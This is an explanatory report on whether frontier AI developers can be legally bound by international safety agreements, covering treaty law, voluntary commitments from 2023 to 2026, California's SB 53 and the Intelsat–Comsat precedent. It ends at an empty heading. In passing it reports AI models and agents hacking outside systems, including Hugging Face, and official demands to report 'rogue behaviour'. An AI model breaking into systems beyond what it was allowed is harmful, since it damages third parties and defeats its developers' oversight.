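# Can private AI developers become bound parties to international safety agreements?

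## What it means for a company to be bound by an international agreement

International agreements set rules that states accept when dealing with one another on matters such as trade, weapons, air travel and pollution. Many are treaties, which are written agreements under international law, normally between states or international organisations. A state that has consented to a treaty in force is called a state party. If it breaks the treaty, the other parties can complain, and some treaties let them take the complaint to a court. A company operating in that state has not consented to the treaty and usually has no obligations to the other parties under it.

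AI fits this arrangement badly. A nuclear arms treaty limits weapons that the signing governments own, but a handful of private companies, the frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As Baker noted in *International law and advanced AI* (2024), those models come almost exclusively from corporate laboratories, which train them on privately made chips and run them in commercial data centres. Governments could sign a good AI safety treaty without changing how anyone trains a model, unless the rules also reached these companies.

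*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals and identifies three main reasons to make the rules international. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require several countries to cooperate. Harm from AI will not stop at national borders. And states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety for fear of falling behind. The paper also reports that many researchers think existing initiatives are insufficient, since many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

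A voluntary commitment here means a public promise that no court or tribunal can enforce as an agreement. A contract is an agreement that a court or tribunal will enforce between its parties, usually under a particular country's law. Companies often sign contracts with governments and international organisations, so a company can make a binding promise to an international body without a treaty.

International legal personality is the capacity to hold rights or duties under international law. States have it in full. Individuals have it in part, since human rights treaties give them rights, and a company can have it for certain limited matters. Whether those matters include making treaties is a separate issue. A company can be capable of holding international duties without actually having any.

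### The usual route, through national law

States mostly deal with private conduct by promising one another to control it. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for example, states parties bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" (United Nations, 2002). Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch.

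A private company that wants to launch a satellite applies to its national regulator for a licence, and the regulator attaches conditions. If the company breaks one, the regulator can punish it under national law. If the satellite damages another country's property, that country has a claim under the treaty against the launching state, but the company itself owes nothing under the treaty. Whether the state can then recover the money from the company depends on the state's own law.

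This works only if the national law exists, and American law still has gaps after almost sixty years. US agencies license launches, re-entries and private remote sensing. But satellite servicing, in-space manufacturing, orbital computing, commercial space stations and lunar operations may not fall squarely within any one agency's mandate, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026). Congress asked for a recommended framework in 2015, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Ten years later the President told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising missions that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly reach. The Office of Space Commerce then proposed a voluntary scheme in *Space Commerce Certification* (2026). By November 2026 officials had chosen four participants for a pilot,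 according to the office's page of the same name.

The treaty also largely leaves each state to decide how strict its supervision will be. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the new process rests on a "presumption of approval" (quoted in SpacePolicyOnline, *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization*, 2026).

The space lawyer Laura Montgomery (2018) argued that an American company caught in the gap can simply go ahead. In her view Article VI is not self-executing, meaning that it is not enforceable federal law until Congress passes an act to implement it, so regulators may not cite it to keep anyone out of space. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee made the same case, and added that the treaty lets states decide which activities need authorisation. That last point is debatable, because Article VI lists no exceptions. But if Article VI is not self-executing,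 the company has no duty to seek permission, while the United States remains answerable to the other parties for whatever the company does.

### Direct and indirect obligations

Any duties the satellite company has are indirect obligations, meaning they apply to it only because a state has put the treaty into its own law. A direct obligation is a duty that an international instrument places on the company itself. *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law* (Vázquez, 2005) showed that the two are easy to confuse because a treaty's wording is a poor guide to which one it creates.

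Vázquez's best example is the Warsaw Convention of 1929, on international air travel, which says a carrier "shall be liable" when a passenger suffers certain injuries. He argued that, strictly speaking, this wording commits states to have their courts apply these rules when deciding claims, rather than imposing liability on the airline directly, as the US Supreme Court has described it. Only a state can breach the convention. In Britain, a treaty has no effect on private parties until Parliament legislates. In the United States, the Constitution can make a treaty part of the law of the land without further legislation, but it is still the Constitution that binds the airline. The American dispute over Article VI is therefore about US law, and a company's duty to get permission for a space mission would be indirect however that dispute is resolved.

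For Vázquez, the clearest sign that an international rule directly binds a private party is an international body with power to enforce the rule against that party. A rule may still bind directly without such a body, because states may create one later, as they did with the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which could try people for acts committed before the tribunals existed. An explicit statement in the treaty would also show a direct obligation. Few rules meet either test. Vázquez called direct regulation "a very narrow exception" and found it mainly in the law on war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour. Even there, some lawyers maintain that only the individuals who acted for a company can be responsible, not the company itself.

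Whether a safety rule binds a company directly or indirectly affects what its directors must consider. Directors must advance shareholders' interests within the law. If the rule is indirect, they formally have to follow only the laws of the countries where the company operates, and their duty changes when those laws change. If the rule is direct, they must also consider enforcement by an international institution, which may not exist yet.

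Vázquez saw no conceptual obstacle to direct obligations, but he thought states would resist them because, if effectively enforced, they would reduce states' control. Suppose a government decides that a treaty rule has become too burdensome and tells its companies to ignore it. Usually the companies can safely obey, because only the state is responsible for the breach. If an international court could penalise the companies themselves, they would risk punishment by following their government's instructions.

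States could avoid that loss by creating direct duties with no enforcement, but Vázquez expected that companies would then comply only as far as it was profitable. States often keep unenforced treaties because they agreed to the rules, fear retaliation, and want a reputation for keeping their word. Vázquez thought these pressures were weaker on private parties, who are far more numerous and have not consented to the rules. This part of his argument applies less well to frontier developers, which are few and could consent to an agreement by signing it. He also observed that voluntary compliance is higher with contracts than elsewhere. However, his remark that companies must survive in a market applies fully to AI developers, and it is hard to say which consideration would matter more.

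Not everyone accepts his starting point. In *In Defence of Direct Obligations for Businesses Under International Human Rights Law*, López Latorre (2020) argued that businesses already have direct obligations, because they have partial legal personality and because whether a duty exists is separate from how it is enforced. Yet he also described these obligations as limited and wholly dependent on states to implement and enforce them. The disagreement therefore matters less than it seems to someone designing an arrangement, because even if such obligations exist, nobody can make a company perform them until a state acts.

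### Five questions to ask of any promise

Names such as "treaty", "accord" and "commitment" tell a reader little about whether a company is really bound. It is more useful to ask:

1. Which law governs the promise?
2. To whom does the company owe it?
3. What exact conduct does it require?
4. Who decides disputes about it?
5. What follows a breach?

Take an invented case. A frontier developer writes on its website, "We will test models before release."

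No law governs this sentence as an agreement, because the company has not agreed anything with anyone. A consumer regulator might step in if the statement misled customers, but the company's offence would be the deception, not the missing test. The sentence is addressed to anyone who reads it, so there is no counterparty, meaning a person or body to whom the company owes the promise and who may complain if the company breaks it. A rival that delayed its own model because it believed the promise would probably have no claim.

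The wording is an even bigger problem. It doesn't specify whether "models" includes a small update to an existing system, or whether giving a model to the company's own engineers or to ten favoured customers counts as a "release". It also doesn't specify what the company must test for, or for how long. The company could run one test, discover that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, release it days later, and still have kept its word. The drafter can't rely on a settled professional meaning of "test" either. Scholefield and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to build evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that changing the prompts in an evaluation could significantly alter the results. Baker described an option for a future treaty under which developers would have to test systems against agreed safety metrics, and a system that failed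 could not be released until someone had shown it to be safe. That version includes a standard and a consequence, though somebody would still have to write the metrics.

The company itself decides any dispute over whether it has kept its promise. If it has broken the promise, it may get some bad press, and it can also delete the written promise.

The same six words get different answers when they appear in a document with legal force:

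| | In a contract with an international body | In a national law that carries out a treaty | In a treaty that binds the company directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | Usually the law that the contract names | The law of the state that passed it | International law |
| Owed to | The international body | The state that passed the law, which itself owes a duty to the other state parties | Whomever the treaty names |
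| Conduct | Whatever the two sides wrote | Whatever the legislature wrote, which may be weaker than the treaty | Whatever the states wrote |
| Who decides | The court or tribunal that the contract names | National regulators and courts | An international body, if states create one |
| After a breach | Compensation, or another remedy in the contract | National penalties; the state may have to answer to other states if it fails to act | Whatever penalty the treaty sets, if any |

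Vague wording would remain a problem under any of these forms. Even a tribunal with full power over the company would have to decide what "test" means, and the company's lawyers would argue for the least demanding reading.

### Where developers stand now

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) concludes that private actors currently have no legal obligation under international human rights law to take precautions against AI as an existential threat. A catastrophe that killed large numbers of people would plainly engage the right to life, but the obligations under that right fall on states, not on AI companies.

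Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty to regulate AI development, whether public or private bodies carry it out. The right to life includes a duty to protect people from threats, and the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, extends that duty to reasonably foreseeable threats even if no one has yet died. Druzin and colleagues combine this with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious and irreversible harm. Their argument extends existing legal reasoning to AI, much of it from environmental cases, and is not a ruling about AI. Even if a court accepted it, the duty would fall on states, above all on a developer's host state (the one where it has its legal seat or does its main work), and would affect the developer only through national regulation.

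Baker described two ways a new treaty might reach private laboratories. The parties could commit to implementing its rules in their domestic law, or the treaty could impose obligations on companies directly, which he noted is less common. Even with direct obligations, he expected that states would probably still have the main responsibility for enforcing the rules and remedying breaches. A developer might then have a duty under international law that only its own government could enforce.

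## Judging the safety promises AI developers have already made

Since 2023, frontier developers have made safety promises, or at least attended events where such promises were made, in Washington, Seoul and London. No law governs these promises as agreements, because they are not treaties and lack the usual features of a contract. An American court would look for an exchange in which each side gives something, terms definite enough to apply, and an intention to be legally bound. A company that calls its promise voluntary has more or less said that it does not intend to be bound.

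The other four questions get more varied answers:

| Promise | Owed to | Conduct | Who decides | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Nobody in particular | Eight commitments, some limited to models beyond the "current" frontier | The company | Bad press |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody in particular | Publish a safety framework and stay below thresholds that the company sets | The company | Bad press |
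| US review framework, August 2026 | The US government, informally | Hand over certain models for up to 30 days before release | Officials decide which models count | No known penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US government, informally | Four layers of controls, with dates added in December | The company | No known penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Nobody in particular | Ten broad principles | Nobody | Nothing |

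### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about managing risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it), help outsiders report vulnerabilities, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The remaining commitments were to report their systems' capabilities and limitations, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer.

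The companies named some subjects for the tests, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, which makes their promise better than "We will test models before release". But the longer text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits any commitment that mentions particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Nobody had the job of deciding whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a model is released. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover almost every important model since. If it means the day of release, a company whose new model is slightly weaker than its best rival's has promised nothing about testing it.

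The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for a second group of companies, has the same clause. It is unclear whether a state law about catastrophic risk would end a promise about watermarks. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noticed a more basic gap when the White House announced the first group. The commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

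The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, which made the group more international than any the US government has arranged. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not stay below the thresholds would not develop or deploy the model.

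That promise is demanding as written, but each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite the framework.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, as *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with public goals that it calls non-binding. Anthropic reasoned that restraint by one company achieves little if competitors carry on. Several developers have since called for slowing down together. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, responded to Anthropic that by its own logic it should push for stronger regulation.

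Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, but its promise was not binding, because the company needed nobody's consent to withdraw it. The change is hard to reconcile with the last part of the Seoul text, but there was no counterparty or tribunal to enforce that text.

### Have the companies kept their word?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well companies had kept their 2023 promises. They wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

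A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights very well but not disclose how, for security reasons. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. But a promise is of little use to outsiders if they can't check it, and the researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

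*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks published under the Seoul promises against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

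These criteria require more than the Seoul text does, so a score of 35% doesn't mean a company broke two-thirds of its promise. The researchers also graded only the written frameworks, so a company could score well with an excellent framework and then ignore it.

Evidence of what developers actually do tends to come from sources other than public documents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Times relied partly on company emails, which a rubric based on public documents could not have taken into account. So no one outside the companies really knows how well they have kept these promises, and the promises did not give outsiders a right to find out.

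### Government review before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). On 4 August leading developers met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for these reviews. The administration decided not to publish the framework.

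Most of what outsiders know about the process comes from people familiar with it, several of whom spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A developer gives the government a nearly launch-ready model. The government keeps it in a high-security environment and logs access in detail, and even the developer's own employees reportedly have limited use of it while it is there. The framework seems to cover closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said that neither term is clearly defined. The framework seems to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using benchmarks that may be secret.

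This arrangement does better than its predecessors on two of the five questions. It has an identifiable recipient, the US government, and someone other than the company makes at least one of the decisions. But a developer faces no known penalty for skipping the review or for releasing a model despite a worrying result.

Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both could be right, because a company may find it very hard to refuse a government that buys its products and can investigate it, even without a legal duty to agree. This kind of pressure is unreliable because officials can apply or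 drop it as they please. Other countries' governments cannot use it at all, and in this case they cannot read what the developers promised.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. The document also goes by the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls:

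- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

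The drafting is better than in 2023 because it is fairly easy to tell whether a board committee exists. However, the reports all go to the company's own board. Mascellino mentions no right for the government or anyone else to read the auditor's findings, and adds that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A moral obligation may well influence an executive who has signed an accord in front of the President and five competitors, but it isn't a legal obligation, and no court would hear a claim that a company had broken it.

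The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories agreed some at a meeting with the task force that Trump set up to deal with AI companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports them from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review its compliance. The statement names SpaceX where the September reports name xAI. SpaceX had taken over xAI earlier in the year, but a proper contract would make clear which company owed the obligation.

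Press reports have made the accord's legal status unclear. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor describing the accord as nonbinding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the same Semafor story for "binding deadlines", but adds that nobody knows what repercussions a company would face for missing them.

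A deadline does not make a promise legally binding, because it doesn't create a counterparty, a judge or a penalty. It does make the required conduct clearer, since on 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or a no. But a company could meet the deadline by signing an engagement letter on 31 December that lets the auditor examine only one minor control, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no date by which to finish.

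The task force has used stronger language elsewhere. In October it told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their products immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but they have stated no penalty so far. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It adopted its charter that day, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. If that work produces a rule with a penalty, the accord's dates could matter a great deal.

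### Did anyone sign the Dumfries House Principles?

King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes policy discussions, then ran confidential talks. The foundation published ten principles on 4 December, which the King marked with a reception at Buckingham Palace. The principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

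Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. ABC News, which carried an Associated Press story, reports only that representatives of several companies were present when the Ditchley Foundation published the principles. The foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to developing them. It quotes George Osborne of OpenAI welcoming the principles but mentions no signatures.

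The foundation ran the process and would have had good reason to publicize any signatures. The safest conclusion is that the companies contributed and some expressed support, but none has been shown to have signed. A published signature page would show that companies had signed, but it would change little else, because the foundation does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system and a principle that AI should be honest does not tell a developer what to do in practice. The Manchester Compact, which the British government wants other governments to agree to in 2027, is a separate project.

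### How other law can make a promise enforceable

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission is the main regulator of promises that mislead customers. It generally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that became final in 2012. Unlike the promises, the order was legally binding. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over accusations that it had violated the order. The commission could take similar action against a frontier developer that falsely told customers it had tested a model.

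A promise about the future is usually deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it when it made it, whereas a statement about the present, such as "an independent auditor has reviewed our controls", is either true or false. The December deadlines may still have some legal effect, because once they pass, a company has to admit that it has no auditor, stay silent, or make a factual claim that someone can check.

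It may also be hard to show that a promise about biological weapons tests affected anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. And a regulator has to be willing to bring the case. Duball noticed that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But state attorneys general can use their own consumer protection laws.

Investors have a stronger reason to care about safety failures, since a serious one could destroy the value of their shares. Under US securities law, they can sue over false statements that mattered to their decision to buy. They usually have to prove that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true, and that they lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss vague claims such as "we take safety seriously" as talk that no sensible investor would rely on. The rules are stricter for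 the documents that accompany a public share offering, where the company can be liable for a material error even if it made the error honestly.

A company can protect itself against investors' claims by disclosing the risks of its technology. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. An investor who read that would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the danger. From a safety point of view, the remedy also goes to the wrong people, because it compensates shareholders for a fall in the share price. People harmed by the model need some other claim. For example, the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI allege that the company broke a California law on computer access when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. As Duball describes it, that claim does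 not depend on any promise by OpenAI.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes safety promises enforceable more directly. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the suit doesn't require a customer or investor who was deceived. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

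The promise now has a governing law, someone to enforce it, a judge and a penalty, but the conduct is still largely up to the developer. SB 53 lists subjects that the framework must address, including thresholds and how the company will reduce risks, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold.

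Making promises enforceable may also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so a pledge in the policy does not automatically become a legal duty. Anthropic removed its pause commitment about a month after SB 53 took effect, though it gave competition as the reason.

A developer that wanted to be bound could copy the accord's four layers into its SB 53 framework and include a date for the auditor's report. California could then take it to court for missing the date. Sofi notes that New York's RAISE Act will add similar obligations in 2027. These would still be duties under American state law, so a foreign government worried about the same model would have to rely on the attorney general of California or New York to enforce them.

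### Are voluntary promises worth having?

The best argument for these promises is that companies can make them faster than Congress can pass a law, and a treaty would take even longer. Trump ordered officials to create a review framework in June and had the companies' agreement in early August. The accord went from signatures to dated milestones in about nine weeks. Congress is at an impasse, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

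Voluntary promises also let companies work out standards before a legislature makes them compulsory. A legislature can't sensibly require an AI safety audit until someone has some idea what the auditor should examine, and the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Similar work has become law before. Companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and California made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers sixteen months later. The European Union's code of practice for AI models draws on the same idea.

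The main criticism of these promises is that they can take the place of laws. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The signatories disagree on what comes next. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Anthropic's experience supports his point about the race, since a company that keeps a demanding promise takes on a burden that its competitors avoid.

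The criticism is strongest where no legislature is ready to act. If a legislature is ready, a specific promise is much more useful to it than a vague one. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December" is already close to a legal rule, though legislators would still have to define independence, decide what the auditor must examine and who may read the report, and add a penalty. A promise like "honest by design" would leave them to write the whole rule themselves.

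## Whether a private body can sign a treaty beside states

Letting a private AI developer sign a treaty would seem to be the simplest way to make it answerable to foreign governments. The law does not entirely rule this out, although international lawyers usually say that only states and the organisations they create can sign treaties. In practice, nearly all signatories are states or such organisations.

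### Who can make a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the main set of rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Article 2 counts only agreements between states as treaties, and only states as parties. If three governments and a developer signed the same document, the developer would not be a party under this definition, even if the document listed it as one.

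The document might still bind the developer. Under Article 3, agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", meaning other bodies with international legal personality, keep whatever legal force they have. The convention still applies between the states that join such agreements. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, left these agreements out mainly to keep its task manageable, not because it thought they had no force.

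Much depends on whether a company can be a subject of international law. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After an armed group killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked the court whether the UN, which is not a state, could claim compensation from a government responsible for injuring one of its agents.

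The court said yes. It reasoned that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike or have the same rights, and that their nature "depends upon the needs of the community". The rights and duties of a body like the UN, unlike those of a state, depend on its purposes and functions, as shown in its founding documents and practice. The UN could not do its work if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together each time it had a claim, so the court concluded that the members had given it the capacity to bring claims on its own.

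States later accepted the same idea for treaty-making. In the preamble to the United Nations (1986) convention on treaties with international organisations, they noted that these organisations have the capacity to make the treaties their work requires. Decades later, the convention still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force, but few people doubt that the UN can sign a treaty.

The 1949 opinion gives a developer some support, since the court did not limit international personality to states and allowed a body to have only part of it. But the UN's functions came from states, whereas a developer's come from its founders and shareholders. The company would need states to give it some international role, and showing that personality would be useful to its business would not be enough. Its capacity would probably extend no further than that role.

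### When a state signs with a company

The world court has been less generous to agreements between a state and a private party. In the *Serbian Loans* case of 1929, French investors held bonds that the Serbian government had issued before the First World War. Serbia wanted to pay in paper francs, which had lost most of their value, and France sued on the investors' behalf for payment in gold francs. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's court, held that any contract other than one between states, acting as subjects of international law, rests on some country's national law. (France still won, because the bonds promised gold.)

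The *Anglo-Iranian Oil* case of 1952 was about a concession that Iran had granted to a British company in 1933, after Britain took an earlier dispute to the League of Nations. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, and Britain sued. The court could hear only certain disputes, including those over treaties that Iran had accepted after a particular date, so Britain argued that the concession was both a contract with the company and a treaty with Britain. The court found that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, to which Britain was not a party, and decided that it had no jurisdiction.

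A developer that signed a safety agreement with one foreign government would probably get the same treatment. It would not matter if the document were called a treaty or if the developer's own government had encouraged it to sign.

However, neither judgment held that a company can never have rights or duties under international law. Both agreements were commercial, and no group of states had agreed to treat them as anything more. Some later arbitrators have gone further. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the arbitrator René-Jean Dupuy accepted that international law could govern an oil contract and that the company had a limited international capacity to enforce its contractual rights, but he did not think this made the contract a treaty.

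Private companies therefore need states' consent to join a treaty, but no principle prevents states from giving it. States have already accepted that some armed groups can hold duties under the laws of war. They could also write a treaty that allows named companies to sign it, gives those companies duties under international law, and lets a tribunal hear claims against them. To call the companies "parties", the treaty would have to define the term differently from the Vienna Convention, which states are free to do.

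Such a clause would work only among the states that accepted it. The court decided in 1949 that the UN had legal personality even towards non-member states, because its founders represented the vast majority of the international community. It would be hard to make that argument for an agreement between, say, five governments and an AI company. A court in a state outside the agreement might well treat the company's signature as part of an ordinary contract, or as having no legal effect.

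### How Comsat signed beside governments

States have already let a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), sign an international agreement alongside governments. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Hadshar, 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and wanted a global system, partly to win over developing countries and partly to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. Congress created Comsat in 1962 to set up the system with other countries. Although Comsat was private, the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Telecommunications carriers and the public each took half its shares.

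In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, an international organisation, to own the satellites. Comsat managed them. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. The most important decisions needed another 12.5%, so some European countries had to agree.

The permanent arrangement took effect in 1973 and consisted of two agreements. States joined the first, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971, United Nations Treaty Series). Its Article II required each state either to sign the second, the Operating Agreement, or to designate a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it. The United States designated Comsat. Most of the other signatories were government departments or state-owned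 bodies, so a private American company owed duties under the same document as foreign public authorities.

The United Nations' *Treaties and international agreements registered or filed and recorded with the Secretariat* (1990) lists the Operating Agreement under its own number. That doesn't prove it was a treaty, because the UN registers what a member state submits without ruling on its legal nature. But it shows that the United States, which submitted it, was willing to present an agreement with a private signatory as an international one. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement*, which set up the Soviet-led rival, also allows each member government to appoint a signatory, so the two-part design was not unique to Western countries.

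#### Votes and money

Intelsat divided its decisions among three main bodies:

| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | The states | One each | General policy, amending the states' treaty, expelling a state |
| Meeting of Signatories | Comsat and the other signatories | One each | Amending the Operating Agreement, general rules on access and charges, expelling a signatory |
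| Board of Governors | Representatives of larger signatories and of groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use of the satellites, with a limit of 40% | Running the system, suspending a signatory |

(Hadshar describes the Meeting of Signatories as having weighted votes, but Article VIII of the treaty gives each signatory one.)

Each signatory's investment share equaled its share of all use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05%. A signatory that accounted for a tenth of the use contributed a tenth of the capital and received a tenth of the returns. If a tribunal ordered Intelsat to pay damages that its insurance didn't cover, the signatories had to pay the rest in proportion to their investment shares.

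The investment share also determined voting power on the Board. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight. A governor with the full 40% could prevent the first kind of majority alone, but needed three allies to prevent the second. Comsat therefore had a great deal of influence after 1973 but could not veto a decision alone.

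The signatories could also bind one another to new rules. An amendment to the Operating Agreement applied to all of them, including those that had voted against it, once the Meeting of Signatories had approved it and enough signatories had accepted it. Acceptance required either two-thirds of the signatories, together holding two-thirds of the investment shares, or 85% of the signatories regardless of shares. A company that objected to an amendment could avoid it only by leaving.

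#### Duties, disputes and penalties

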